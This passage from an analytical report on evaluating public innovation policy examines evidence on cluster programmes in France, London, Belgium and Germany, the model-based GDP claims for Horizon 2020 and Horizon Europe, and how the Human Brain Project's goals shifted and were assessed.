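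The choice of firms probably matters more. Mar and Massard left out mid-sized companies, which Ben Hassine and Mathieu included. France Stratégie's *Competitiveness clusters* (2020), a follow-up with data up to 2015, found an average of €2.50 of extra research per euro of subsidy in small and medium-sized firms and no measurable gain in larger ones. Including larger firms would therefore dilute any effect on jobs too.

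The findings on patents differ for another reason. *The French cluster policy put to the test with differences-in-differences estimates* compared 94 French regions from 1997 to 2008 and found a small increase in patenting where the policy was in force. A regional count includes patents by universities and by firms outside the clusters, so it can rise while members' own patents do not. It also cannot separate the effect of doing more research from any improvement in how productive that research was. The data stopped about three years after the clusters started, too soon for much of the research they funded to have produced a patent.

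Even the increase in research spending may not be due entirely to the clusters. Bellégo and Dortet-Bernardet (2013), in *La participation aux pôles de compétitivité*, also found more research and no short-term change in turnover or patents. But France made its research tax credit much more generous towards the end of the period they studied, and they could not separate the effects of the two policies. Although any firm could claim the credit, it could still have affected the comparison if cluster firms did more research and so had more to claim.

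The government evidently noticed that research was not turning into products. It began a third phase in 2013 with the specific purpose of substantially increasing economic results. The CESE, an official advisory council, likewise urged the clusters to turn from a "project factory" into a "product factory".

### London's Tech City was growing already

In November 2010 David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, announced a plan to "accelerate" the cluster of about 2,800 technology firms around Old Street roundabout in east London. Under the name Tech City, the government marketed the area to investors, helped selected firms and encouraged networking. In *A Tale of Tech City*, Nathan, Vandore and Whitehead (2012) argued that policymakers knew less about the cluster than they needed to.

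Supporters could point to growth such as the rise in venture capital investment in London technology firms, from £384 million in 2013 to £1.8 billion in 2018. But the cluster had grown for years without government help, and the press had started writing about "Silicon Roundabout" in 2008. In *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?*, Nathan (2019) tried to separate the policy's effect from the growth already under way.

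Nathan, an economist at University College London, defined the cluster as 25 small census areas within a kilometre of the roundabout and matched them with 213 similar areas elsewhere in London. The two groups failed the test for parallel trends because their numbers of technology firms were already growing at different rates before 2011. Nathan therefore preferred synthetic control, which compares Tech City with a weighted mixture of other areas. The weights are chosen so that the mixture follows Tech City closely in the years before the policy, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce a gap that large, Nathan repeated the exercise for each of the other areas as though it had received the policy.

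The number of digital technology sites, mostly hardware and software firms, was 27 per cent higher than in the stand-in, and their jobs were 44 per cent higher, or 1,167 jobs in all. This suggests that the policy made the cluster bigger. But when Nathan reran the test as if the policy had started in 2008, before it existed, seven of the ten measures still showed a significant "effect".

| Gap between Tech City and its stand-in | 2008–10, average | 2008–10, per year | 2011–17, average | 2011–17, per year |
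|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technology sites | 35% | 11.6% | 27% | 3.9% |
| Digital technology jobs | 28% | 9.5% | 44% | 6.3% |
| Digital content sites | 19% | 6.3% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Digital content jobs | 18% | 6.1% | 12% | 1.8% |

(Digital content means advertising, design, media and similar work. Neither of the estimates for its jobs reaches the usual 5 per cent standard of statistical significance.)

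Nathan concluded from the yearly figures that most of the apparent effects began before the rollout and that the programme may have added little. But these figures are crude, because Nathan divided each average gap by the number of years, which makes a one-off jump of a given size look less than half as big over seven years as over three. Without that division, technology sites still did better before the policy than after it, but technology jobs did better after it. The timing test means the policy can't be credited with the whole gap, but it doesn't show that the policy had no effect on jobs.

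The evidence that firms became more productive is weaker. Revenue per worker rose by 14 per cent in digital content firms and fell by 4 per cent in digital technology firms, though the fall was only marginally significant. Neither result was significant in any of the eight variations of the method that Nathan tried. Nathan also found no increase in episodes of very fast growth. The campaign had set out to attract foreign investment, but most of the new arrivals were British-owned. By 2016–17 nearly a quarter of arrivals had moved from elsewhere in London, which added firms to Tech City but not necessarily to London as a whole.

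In a later article, *Policies aimed at boosting East London's tech cluster had mixed results*, Nathan still gave the policy some credit, arguing that it showed government could influence a cluster without spending huge sums. If so, the policy influenced the cluster's size and make-up more than its firms' performance.

### Two Belgian regions, two results

Flanders and Wallonia, Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking regions, run separate cluster programmes that subsidise joint research by firms. Economists have reached different conclusions about whether member firms become more productive. They measured total factor productivity, the output a firm gets beyond what would be expected from its labour, equipment and materials.

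Wallonia's government chose its first five clusters in 2006 to set off "a new growth dynamic" and help the region catch up with European averages. By July 2016 it had committed more than €550 million to some 300 projects. Dujardin and colleagues compared 191 funded firms with 15,548 others in Wallonia and Brussels between 2003 and 2011, using double and triple differences. The funded firms were larger and more productive to begin with. Funding had no significant effect on their productivity or the value of their exports, though these firms did export a slightly wider range of products.

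Employment and value added rose slightly in the year a firm entered the programme. That timing is more consistent with firms hiring people to carry out their new projects than with growth from research results. Dujardin and colleagues advised caution about even these small gains and wanted more years of data.

The Flemish result is much more encouraging. Flanders launched its Spearhead Clusters in 2017, in fields such as chemistry, food and logistics, explicitly to back industries that were already strong. Angelino, Czarnitzki and Volckaert (2025), in *Cluster policy, innovation, and firm productivity*, found that membership raised firms' productivity by about 4 per cent. The effect was smaller when members were farther apart, which suggests firms were learning from one another.

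In a 2024 working paper, Angelino and colleagues followed 10,965 firms from 2013 to 2020, 623 of which joined a cluster. Before the programme, members had 290 employees on average, compared with 79 in other firms, and were already more productive. But the two groups' productivity had moved in parallel before 2017, a check that Tech City failed. Matching members with similar firms gave an estimated effect on productivity of 2.1 to 3.4 per cent. A method that allows for firms joining in different years gave 4.1 per cent, with the effect growing over time. The lowest estimate, from a simpler measure of productivity, was 1 per cent.

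The 4 per cent estimate may be too high. The typical member had a turnover of €36 million, so 4 per cent more output from the same inputs would be worth about €1.4 million a year, while the membership fee is under €1,000. Members also put staff time and money into projects, but if the return were that large, it is odd that so few eligible firms joined. Angelino and colleagues also excluded firms that left after a single year, reasoning that they would have gained little. Those firms may have left because they found the cluster useless, in which case excluding them would raise the average. The result is also fairly sensitive to hidden trends. It stops being statistically significant if members would have diverged from other firms after 2017 anyway by more than half the largest divergence seen before then, although that earlier divergence was itself small.

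Some of the 4 per cent gain may also come from research subsidies rather than from belonging to a network. *Do cluster initiatives boost productivity?*, a version of the study for the Flemish government's innovation agency, left members' participation in projects for further research.

The two Belgian results conflict less than they seem to. The Walloon study had only 191 funded firms, so it could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 per cent. It also covered the financial crisis, and it measured the effect of funding, whereas the Flemish study measured the effect of membership. Still, nobody has shown that the Flemish programme succeeded because of its design, so other governments would not know which parts of it to copy.

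### From research to economic results

Germany's federal and state governments have run cluster programmes for about 25 years. Rothgang, Lageman and Scholz (2021), in *Why are there so few hard facts*, reviewed the evaluations and found a pattern much like the French one. Firms in joint projects raised their research spending slightly and built wider networks, but there was little evidence on their longer-run sales or productivity. Contrary to Mar and Massard's finding in France, firms that joined a cluster without getting a funded project showed no relevant effects in most cases.

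Rothgang and colleagues blamed the gap partly on the nature of the programmes. A cluster policy is meant to change relations among firms, laboratories and a whole region, and comparing individual firms captures only part of that. Results from one programme transfer poorly to another. Good data are also expensive to collect, so academics mostly reuse what government-commissioned evaluators have gathered, which seldom covers firms outside the programme. Policymakers often show little interest in measuring impact, and some of their targets are vague, contradictory or unrealistic.

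Short evaluations can also make a temporary effect look lasting. Rothgang and colleagues describe a study of BioRegio, a German contest that funded biotechnology clusters. Research networks in the winning clusters expanded strongly at first, but in the long run they looked much like the networks in losing clusters that received ordinary biotechnology grants.

Delay can also hide benefits, since research may take a decade to affect sales. This is the best defence of the French clusters, as the main firm-level studies end in 2012. But the fund that paid for most of their joint projects favoured products that firms could launch in the short or medium term, so some increase in sales should have been visible by then. Firm-level studies would also miss benefits that spread to outsiders. France Stratégie's follow-up found that research spending grew faster in areas where more firms joined a cluster,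 but it found no solid evidence of gains in neighbouring areas. Angelino and colleagues also cite a French study that found indirect harm to firms outside the industries that the clusters targeted.

A government can therefore reasonably expect a cluster programme to increase research in small and medium-sized firms, and perhaps to add a few research jobs. It has much less reason to expect higher sales or exports within about seven years, and the evidence for higher productivity comes mainly from Flanders. This weakens any launch projection that forecasts GDP by multiplying research spending by a fixed factor, because the method depends on research leading to economic gains, which the French and Walloon studies could not find.

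## The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme

Horizon 2020 was the European Union's main research and innovation programme from 2014 to 2020. Its three priorities were excellent science, industrial leadership and societal challenges. It funded work ranging from basic research, including much of the Human Brain Project, to product trials. The European Commission, which ran the programme, puts its budget at €75.6 billion, while the EU's auditors put it at €79 billion, including nuclear research.

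Horizon 2020 had a broader goal than most missions. According to the Commission's *Ex post evaluation of Horizon 2020, the EU framework programme for research* (2024), its core mission was "to drive economic growth and create jobs". Before the launch, the Commission used an economic model to forecast that the programme would raise EU GDP by somewhat under 1 per cent by 2030.

Horizon 2020's final evaluation, published in January 2024, put the gain at an average of €15.9 billion a year, or €429 billion in total from 2014 to 2040, according to *The Final Evaluation of Horizon 2020 Has Been Published*, a summary by UKRO, the Brussels office of Britain's public research funder. On its programme page, *Horizon 2020 (2014-2020)*, the European Commission promises that each euro of cost will "ultimately bring five euros in benefits to EU citizens by 2040".

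Dividing the later figure by the earlier one would not show how much of the forecast gain was delivered, because the forecast is for a single year and the later estimate is a total over 27 years. The later estimate averages €15.9 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the EU's annual GDP. Research takes time to pay off, so the gain in 2030 could be well above that average, but the later estimate still looks considerably smaller than the forecast. Both figures are model estimates, not measurements.

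### From a grant to GDP

Two of the main models economists use for EU research programmes are NEMESIS, developed by a group of European economists, and RHOMOLO, which belongs to the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. With either model, modellers calculate GDP with and without the programme and treat the difference as its effect.

NEMESIS covers each industry in each member state. An industry's stock of knowledge grows when it spends more on research, and when other industries and countries do research it can use. After a delay, the extra knowledge lowers the industry's costs and improves its products, so it sells more. Old knowledge gradually loses its value.

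RHOMOLO divides the EU into more than 200 regions that trade with one another. In the model, grants first raise spending in the regions that receive them. The modellers then raise those regions' productivity by an amount based on earlier studies of the returns to research, and trade spreads part of the gain to other regions. Wages and prices also change, so a laboratory that hires engineers makes them more expensive for other employers. RHOMOLO is more realistic in this respect than EY's model of the Canadian clusters, which left out these changes. Modellers can also use RHOMOLO to subtract the effect of the taxes that pay for the grants.

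The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, as a much simpler invented model can show. Suppose a programme gives firms €100 million and they add €20 million of their own. Once the research takes effect, each euro spent on it raises output by 40 cents in the first year. Half of that gain goes to the firms that did the research and half to others that learn from it. The whole gain then shrinks by 10 per cent a year as the knowledge ages.

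| Assumption changed | GDP per euro of grant after 10 years of gains | After 20 years of gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.1 | €4.2 |
| Firms add no money of their own | €2.6 | €3.5 |
| Others learn nothing from the research | €1.6 | €2.1 |
| Knowledge loses 20 per cent of its value a year | €2.1 | €2.4 |
| A third of the research would have happened anyway | €2.1 | €2.8 |
| All four changes together | €0.6 | €0.7 |

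With the same grants, the programme returns four times its cost in the first row and never recovers its cost in the last.

The benefit to others is probably the hardest of these assumptions to check, because it appears in firms that had no contact with the programme. It is also the best reason to use a model, because comparison-group studies can miss such benefits and no one can observe a Europe without Horizon 2020. But the gain to the funded firms is also an assumption, and the French and Walloon cluster studies mostly did not find it.

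The last assumption in the table concerns the baseline. Without an EU programme, member states would have kept their contributions and might have spent some of the money on their own research. A modeller who assumes they would have spent none of it on research credits Horizon 2020 with all the research it funded, but if they would have spent all of it, the programme adds only whatever makes EU research better than national research, such as collaboration across borders or stiffer competition for grants.

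### Running the model again afterwards

An ex post evaluation that uses a model of this kind is mostly a second forecast with better information about spending, so it is a weak check on the first.

In the invented example, the sponsor expects €100 million of grants to add €422 million to GDP over 20 years. Suppose the programme spends only €95 million. An evaluator who enters that amount in the same model gets €401 million and can report that the programme delivered 95 per cent of the promised GDP gain. The figure would be the same even if every project had failed, because the evaluator entered the projects' spending rather than their results.

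Real evaluators can do better than this because they know which countries and industries received the money, when they received it and how much the participants added. They can also lower the assumed return if newer research suggests it was too high. But estimates of how research affects productivity come largely from data on other spending in other years, so rerunning the model cannot refute them, even if the programme went badly.

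The Commission's choice of period makes the problem worse, because 17 of the 27 years in the €429 billion estimate were still in the future when it published the evaluation, and those years probably contain most of the gains. Even in 2040, GDP statistics will not show whether the estimate was right, because a gain of 0.1 per cent is smaller than many routine revisions to a year's GDP.

### Five euros, six or eleven

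The Commission's estimate of €429 billion in GDP from a budget of €75.6 billion works out to about €5.7 per euro. That is at least plausible, since it falls within the range of 3 to 8 that Canada's budget officer took from a European review and is far below the 25 that the supercluster forecast required.

Its headline ratio of five is a little lower, probably because it uses a wider measure of cost. *Ex post evaluation H2020*, a set of slides on the findings, refers to the programme's cost "to society". That would normally include participants' own spending, which the slides put at 23 cents per euro of EU money. Adding this to the budget lowers the ratio from 5.7 to 4.6.

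The news outlet Science|Business cited a different figure from the same evaluation, 57 cents of private investment per EU euro. The two figures presumably count different money, but with 57 cents the same division gives only 3.6. Private money is also a cost in a cost-benefit ratio, although it raises GDP in a model and officials usually present it as a sign of success. The Commission had set no target for private investment in Horizon 2020, so neither figure can show whether the programme attracted as much as it should have.

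Economists usually discount later gains, giving them less weight than immediate ones, which also lowers the ratio. At a rate of 4 per cent a year, the €4.2 in the invented example falls to about €3.4. Counting gains over a longer period raises the ratio, so a sponsor has some freedom to choose a period that makes the programme look better.

Published ratios for the successor programme, Horizon Europe, differ widely. The news report *Every euro invested in Horizon Europe programme to generate up to €11* (Agence Europe, 2025) gave two estimates from the Commission's interim evaluation.

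| Programme | Gains counted up to | GDP per euro of EU money | Benefit per euro of cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020 | 2040 | €5.7 | about €5 |
| Horizon Europe | 2045 | up to €11 | up to €6 |

(The €5.7 is the division above; the other figures are the Commission's.)

Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe both mostly give competitive research grants, and both estimates cover roughly 25 years, yet the estimated GDP gain per euro is nearly twice as high for Horizon Europe. Some of the gap arises because "up to" marks the top of a range. Different modelling assumptions are a more likely explanation for the rest than a sudden doubling in the value of European research. For Horizon Europe alone, a sponsor can quote either 11 euros of GDP per euro or a benefit-cost ratio of 6.

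### What happened to the firms

The Commission also compared firms that won Horizon 2020 money with firms whose high-quality applications were turned down, which gave it evidence that did not depend on these models. According to UKRO, employment grew 20 per cent more in the winning firms, and their turnover and total assets grew 30 per cent more.

Rejected applicants were ambitious enough to apply for the same grants, which makes them a much better comparison group than the average firm, the best comparison Canada's government could offer for its clusters. The evaluators also restricted the analysis to comparable companies and followed them for several years before and after the funding. Even so, the winners had generally impressed the selection panels more, so selection may explain part of the difference, a problem that Campbell's strict cut-off would have dealt with better.

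The 20 per cent difference in employment could partly reflect people hired to carry out the funded projects, as in Wallonia. The turnover result is harder to dismiss, and it is far better than anything the French studies found, perhaps because Horizon 2020 picked better projects or gave firms more money. But even if the grants caused the whole difference, that would not confirm the €429 billion. Some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of competitors, and much of the money went to universities and public institutes rather than firms.

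### The auditors' report of October 2026

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, had questioned the programme's economic side before. Research Professional News' *Initial assessment of EU R&D programme* described an analysis in which the auditors used the Commission's own targets and data and found the industrial and societal parts of Horizon 2020 off course. In a 2020 report on the SME Instrument, a Horizon 2020 scheme for small and medium-sized firms, the Court said the Commission's monitoring did not assess the scheme's true impact.

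The European Court of Auditors returned to the subject in special report 24/2026, *EU funding for innovation and competitiveness* (2026), which examined the industrial leadership priority. This priority had about €17 billion, or 22 per cent of the budget, and was meant to help firms innovate and grow. Nearly 80 per cent of that money went to six fields: information technology, nanotechnology, advanced materials, biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and space. The rest paid for risk finance and support to smaller firms. In its headline for *El Tribunal de Cuentas alerta de que las ayudas de la UE* (2026), the Spanish news agency Europa Press said that EU innovation aid barely reaches the market.

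The way the Commission chose projects is part of the explanation. The European Court of Auditors accepted that the Commission had followed the EU's strategic priorities, but found that it had not systematically directed money to the projects with the most potential to innovate and expand. The Commission had analysed what innovative firms needed, but did not make proper use of that analysis when it planned its calls for proposals. Selection panels were supposed to score each proposal for its likely impact, but they applied that criterion inconsistently. Small and medium-sized firms rarely led joint projects.

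The funding also favoured technologies at an early stage of development, which did little to bring products to market. There is a good case for spending public money on early-stage research, because private investors tend to avoid it and more of its benefits may spread to other firms. But favouring it was an odd way to pursue a priority whose stated purpose was to strengthen companies, and a poor basis for promising growth soon.

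Horizon 2020 had schemes to bring inventions to market, but the auditors judged their success limited. The SME Instrument supported technology transfer effectively but had only modest results in getting products sold. Few potential users knew about the Commission's tools for passing on research findings. It remained unclear how much the loans and investments managed by the European Investment Bank Group had helped firms to innovate or commercialise anything.

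That uncertainty stems from how the Commission monitored the programme. The auditors found that its objectives and indicators were not designed to measure how participants fared economically or how their capacity to innovate changed. They also found that the monitoring did not focus on individual participants or continue for long. Such monitoring could easily miss a product that a firm began selling in 2024 after finishing its project in 2019, or an invention that a firm shelved.

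The auditors found that the ex post evaluation had not assessed the programme's contribution to participants' economic performance or capacity to innovate, and that the Commission's assumptions and methods may have made the results too optimistic. They did not find that the results were wrong, but this criticism comes from the EU's own auditor and concerns evaluations that the Commission cites as proof of value for money.

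The first of these findings seems to conflict with the comparison of winners and rejected applicants, which looks like such an assessment. The auditors evidently did not consider it sufficient. One good reason would be that an average across all participating firms does not show whether a particular part of the programme worked, so the Commission cannot use it to judge whether the €17 billion for industrial leadership was well spent.

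In fairness to the Commission, the auditors acknowledged that the Horizon 2020 regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states had adopted, did not require it to evaluate the effects on participants. The legislators approved a programme for growth and jobs without requiring anyone to find out whether the firms it funded had grown because of it. The Commission's evaluation was also fairly open about weaknesses, since the slides list uneven use of research results as an area for improvement. Neither the lack of a legal requirement nor this openness makes the five-to-one ratio more reliable.

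### Horizon Europe and its missions

In 2018 the Commission forecast that Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, would add between €800 billion and €975 billion to GDP over 25 years, and said each euro could return up to €11. The interim evaluation of April 2025 repeated the €11 figure. On a budget of €93.5 billion, that comes to about €1,030 billion, slightly more than the top of the original range. Agence Europe reported that the programme was "delivering on its promise".

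The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence of delivery, because Horizon Europe was only four years old, many of its projects were unfinished, and the predicted gains extend to 2045. By then the Commission could count mostly inputs and outputs. The European IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advice service on intellectual property, said in its summary of the evaluation that countries with weaker research systems now took part in 58 per cent of joint projects, up from 47 per cent under Horizon 2020. It also called the new European Innovation Council a "game-changer", because each euro that the council's fund invested in companies had attracted more than three from private investors. Some of those investors would probably have backed promising companies anyway. The European Court of Auditors considered the effectiveness of Horizon Europe's new tools unproven.

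Horizon Europe also introduced the five EU missions, and the interim evaluation covered them about five years before their 2030 targets fall due. The programme's regulation sets sensible indicators for the missions' outputs, then their outcomes, and finally whether each mission met its target. In 2025 evaluators could say a lot about the outputs but very little about whether the missions would meet their targets. For example, the cities mission had chosen its 100 EU cities in 2022, which was necessary but gives almost no indication of how many will be climate-neutral by 2030.

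Even so, the missions will be easier to check than the GDP forecast. Cities can measure their emissions, and by the early 2030s anyone should be able to compare the results with the target, provided the cities all count emissions in the same way. It will be harder to show that the mission caused any reductions. The participating cities volunteered, so they may already have been keener on climate policy than others, and national laws are also pushing cities to cut emissions. Cities that applied but were not chosen would make a natural comparison group.

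Much larger sums will soon depend on evaluations of this kind. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a new Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, on which the European Court of Auditors (2026) has issued an opinion. Together with a planned European Competitiveness Fund, it would have about €409 billion, or 21 per cent of the proposed EU budget. To find out what that money does for companies, the Commission will have to record the sales and staff numbers of both funded firms and rejected applicants from the start of the grants until years after they end.

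## The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project should be easier to judge than Horizon 2020's effect on GDP, because its best-known goal was the technical one of simulating a whole human brain on a supercomputer. The EU funded it from 2013 to 2023, partly through Horizon 2020. According to the project's final brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part. They never built the simulation. Yet *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an official review for the Commission, found that the project had "achieved impressive results". Both statements are accurate, because the project had several goals and the reviewers did not judge it against the simulation goal.

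### A brain within ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, came up with the idea for the simulation. In his TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) described a mission to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain" and said, "We can do it within 10 years." He was describing Blue Brain, an earlier Swiss project, so it would be unfair to hold the EU to that promise. But Markram later founded and directed the Human Brain Project. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, he said that it, too, would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

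The project's written goals were more cautious. The Human Brain Project's October 2010 proposal gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", which would need computers at least a thousand times more powerful than any then existing. By the October 2012 proposal, which Ciencia en Canoa (2013) reproduced from the project's website, the goal was "to build a completely new ICT infrastructure", meaning shared computing tools and data. These would help scientists to understand the brain "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities", though the proposal's summary gave no date for achieving the emulation.

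In public, the project's backers still promised much more. While competing for EU money, they wrote in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that they would eventually have "a unified working model of the brain", accurate down to its molecules.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project from six finalists. Each would receive €1 billion over ten years, according to the Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013). The announcement, as republished by EuropaWire (2013), described a facility for developing "the most detailed model of the brain" and, in time, personalised treatments for neurological disease. In McGill's *The Human Brain Project winner of the largest European scientific funding competition*, one of the partners said the goal was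 to reconstruct the brain "piece by piece" in supercomputer models.

Only half of the headline €1 billion was for the core project, according to *HBP Flagship state of play* (Mortensen and Lippert, 2018). The other half was for "partnering projects", which national governments and other funders were supposed to pay for. The project eventually received €607 million, 61% of the headline figure, of which €406 million came from the EU. Research Professional News had already reported in 2015 that EU funding was shrinking and national agencies were reluctant to join. The smaller budget partly excuses the project for delivering less, but it probably doesn't explain the missing simulation, which many scientists had thought far-fetched from the start.

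### The revolt of 2014

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and eighteen laboratories lost their place. That July more than 150 neuroscientists signed an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), and Scientific American later reported more than 800 signatures. The signatories called the project's approach "overly narrow", demanded a transparent review and threatened to boycott the partnering projects. If the Commission could not arrange such a review, they wanted it to spend the money on broader neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers.

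The signatories doubted that a project built around computing would achieve what they described as its original goal, "understanding brain function and its effect on society". They were not complaining that the simulation was late. Zach Mainen, one of the signatories, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that "contrary to how it was sold", the project had no realistic plan for understanding brain function. According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's leaders replied that their fundamental objective was "to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities worldwide", which is so broad that any large research project could hardly fail to meet it.

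Two reviews in March 2015 largely supported the critics. The Commission's reviewers, quoted in The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), a mediation committee of 27 scientists found the project "overly ambitious" about both whole-brain simulation and health benefits, but backed its computing platforms. The mediators asked for concrete objectives achievable in the time available. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that they also wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller parts. The board had already voted in February to disband the executive committee.

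The project now put infrastructure first. In slides from September 2015, the Human Brain Project (2015) said it was moving towards a European infrastructure for neuroscience and aimed to join the EU's official roadmap of research infrastructures by 2018. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016), in *The Human Brain Project*, wrote that "the project objectives were adjusted" and that the primary objective "has been confirmed" as building this infrastructure. The 2012 proposal had included the infrastructure, so "confirmed" was defensible, but it made a change of priorities sound like continuity. Emulating the brain remained a distant aim, and *HBP FPA*, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's summary of the project's later framework agreement, still includes the word "ultimately".

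The goals changed early in the project. The first phase, which ended in March 2016, had a budget of €55 million, about 14 per cent of what the EU eventually paid. So the project had more than seven years and most of its money left to pursue the revised goals.

### What the project built

The atlas is probably the clearest success. It maps more than 200 areas of the human brain, based on post-mortem slices a fiftieth of a millimetre thick. Because it combines the brains of several people, it gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given area. Researchers used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. Pipa and colleagues thought it might be the most complete atlas of its kind. Not all of the atlas resulted from the project. One component, BigBrain, a reconstruction of a single brain in nearly cellular detail, appeared in *Science* in June 2013, four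 months before the project started.

EBRAINS, the project's infrastructure, is an online platform where scientists can find the atlas, other data, software and computing time. The project reported 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions by September 2023. Pipa and colleagues cautioned that the usage figures did not separate out people who had logged in only once, and that they had no exact count of users from outside the project. Even if the 1,491 institutions included all 155 project partners, about nine in ten institutions were outside the project. EBRAINS joined the official roadmap in 2021, three years later than planned.

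The project also developed two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons and may use much less energy than ordinary chips. Researchers can use both through EBRAINS, and a start-up is selling a second version of SpiNNaker, with pilot projects at BMW and Infineon. Earlier EU projects had begun some of this work, so the Human Brain Project deserves credit only for developing the machines further and opening them to outsiders.

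The project's most advanced medical application is a computer model of an individual patient's epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes stop seizures by removing the tissue where they begin. To estimate where that is, researchers simulate seizures by combining scans of the patient's brain with equations for how activity spreads. A clinical trial called EPINOV, which began in June 2019, recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether this makes surgery more successful. The results were still pending when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024. Even so, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote in the foreword that the project had "pioneered early and accurate diagnosis of brain-related conditions".

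Researchers did simulate whole brains, but not in the way Markram had described. They mostly used population models, which replace the neurons in each region with a few equations for their average activity. Such models can be useful, and the epilepsy work depends on them, but they leave out individual cells.

Cell-by-cell simulation of the whole brain remained far off. The project's map of one part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, has about 40 billion synapses, or connections between neurons. The notes to Markram's talk give a figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain, which is 2,500 times as many. According to Mortensen and Lippert, simulating one second of activity in the same part of a mouse's hippocampus took five hours on a German supercomputer, or 18,000 times as long. Computers have improved since, but another obstacle is linking the microscopic scale to behaviour.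 Pipa and colleagues wrote that this work was still at an early stage.

### The Commission's ten-year assessment

The European Commission published the assessment in September 2024. Its web page for the report, *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), credits the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* presented the conclusions as those of independent scientists. The panel consisted of four professors, in fields such as neuroinformatics and psychology, and a research director from a company in Barcelona.

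The panel was not fully independent. The head of the department that had funded the project appointed the panel's members, and Commission officials assisted them. All five had also previously helped monitor or evaluate the project. This gave them knowledge that newcomers would have lacked, but harsh conclusions might have reflected badly on their own earlier advice.

Most of their evidence came from the project or its funder: the project's final report, brochures and activity reports, the Commission's periodic reviews, and the evaluation of Horizon 2020. They interviewed people inside the project, naming Jan Bjaalie, Steve Furber and Katrin Amunts, its scientific research director. Their list of evidence includes no interviews with the scientists who signed the open letter, and no study of what neuroscientists would have found if the EU had given them the same money as ordinary grants, as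 the signatories had proposed.

The panel's choice of goal mattered even more. Its task was to judge whether the project had met the project's own "specific objectives" and those of the EU's scheme for large, long-term projects. In its summary, the panel described the specific objective as building a computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data. In its history of the project, it quoted a fuller goal from the original grant proposal. That goal ends with emulating the brain's computational capabilities, but the panel did not assess in its summary or conclusions whether the project did that.

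The panel also reported that the project had exceeded its targets for nine of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data to it. The summary doesn't give results for the other six, or the dates when the project set the targets. Exceeding a target for user numbers means much more if the project set it in 2016 than in 2022, when it already had a good idea of what the numbers would be.

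Some of the economic evidence is weak. The panel calculated that the project's 12 start-ups had increased the number of European neurotechnology companies by 4.8 per cent, dividing 12 by the 249 companies in the participating countries. But its list of the 12 includes one company based in the United States and two that it marks "key user only". The calculation also holds only if none of the companies would have existed without the project.

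The panel also made errors about the project's history. It dated the mediation report to March 2014, four months before the open letter that led to it, and described the whole €607 million as EU funding, although according to the project's brochure the figure includes partners' contributions. These errors don't undermine the scientific findings. The panel also acknowledged that industry's involvement was modest and that scientists still do not fully understand the brain.

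### One project, several verdicts

| Who stated the goal | Goal | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, as the project's director | Simulate the human brain at cellular level within a decade | Not achieved |
| Proposal, 2010 | "Pave the way" to a complete simulation | Some progress, but no clear test |
| Proposal, 2012 | Build a new computing infrastructure | Achieved |
| Proposal, 2012 | "Ultimately" emulate the brain's capabilities | Not achieved, but no deadline |
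| Commission, 2013 | Develop the most detailed model of the brain | Arguably achieved for anatomy |
| Commission, 2013 | Personalised treatment of brain diseases | Epilepsy trial unfinished |
| Open letter, 2014 | Understand how the brain functions | Limited progress |
| Project leaders, 2016 | Build a European research infrastructure | Achieved |

The project does best against the two infrastructure goals, which are close to the one the panel used. One of them dates from 2012, so the project's defenders can fairly say that it did not invent an easier target after failing at a harder one. But simulating the brain was also an aim of the project, not just a misunderstanding by the press. The final brochure opens with a modest goal from 2012, to "lay the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research, and says that the project "has delivered". A few pages later it refers to "the original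 aim of large-scale, detailed brain simulations", which it leaves to future supercomputers.

Critics think the grander promise won the project its funding. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told Scientific American that it might not have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is another example of Campbell's overadvocacy trap, with the added problem that four other finalists lost. If the promised simulation swayed the judges, those teams lost to a project that nobody carried out and never got to compete against the more modest one that replaced it. It is unclear how much the simulation swayed the judges, because they also had a written proposal that put infrastructure first.

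Defenders reply that a project should drop a goal once it learns the goal is poor. Their case is strong here because outside scientists had recommended the change in a published report, and the project had spent little of its money by then. A March 2015 article, reposted by Midtown Blogger (2015), called the new aim "more modest, but still magnificent". John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, considered EBRAINS a valuable tool and argued that big science need not always be about moonshots.

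These positions are compatible because the critics object to how the project won its funding, while the defenders approve of how it later spent the money. But a funder who accepts only the defenders' argument gives future applicants a reason to promise a simulated brain and then deliver only a database.

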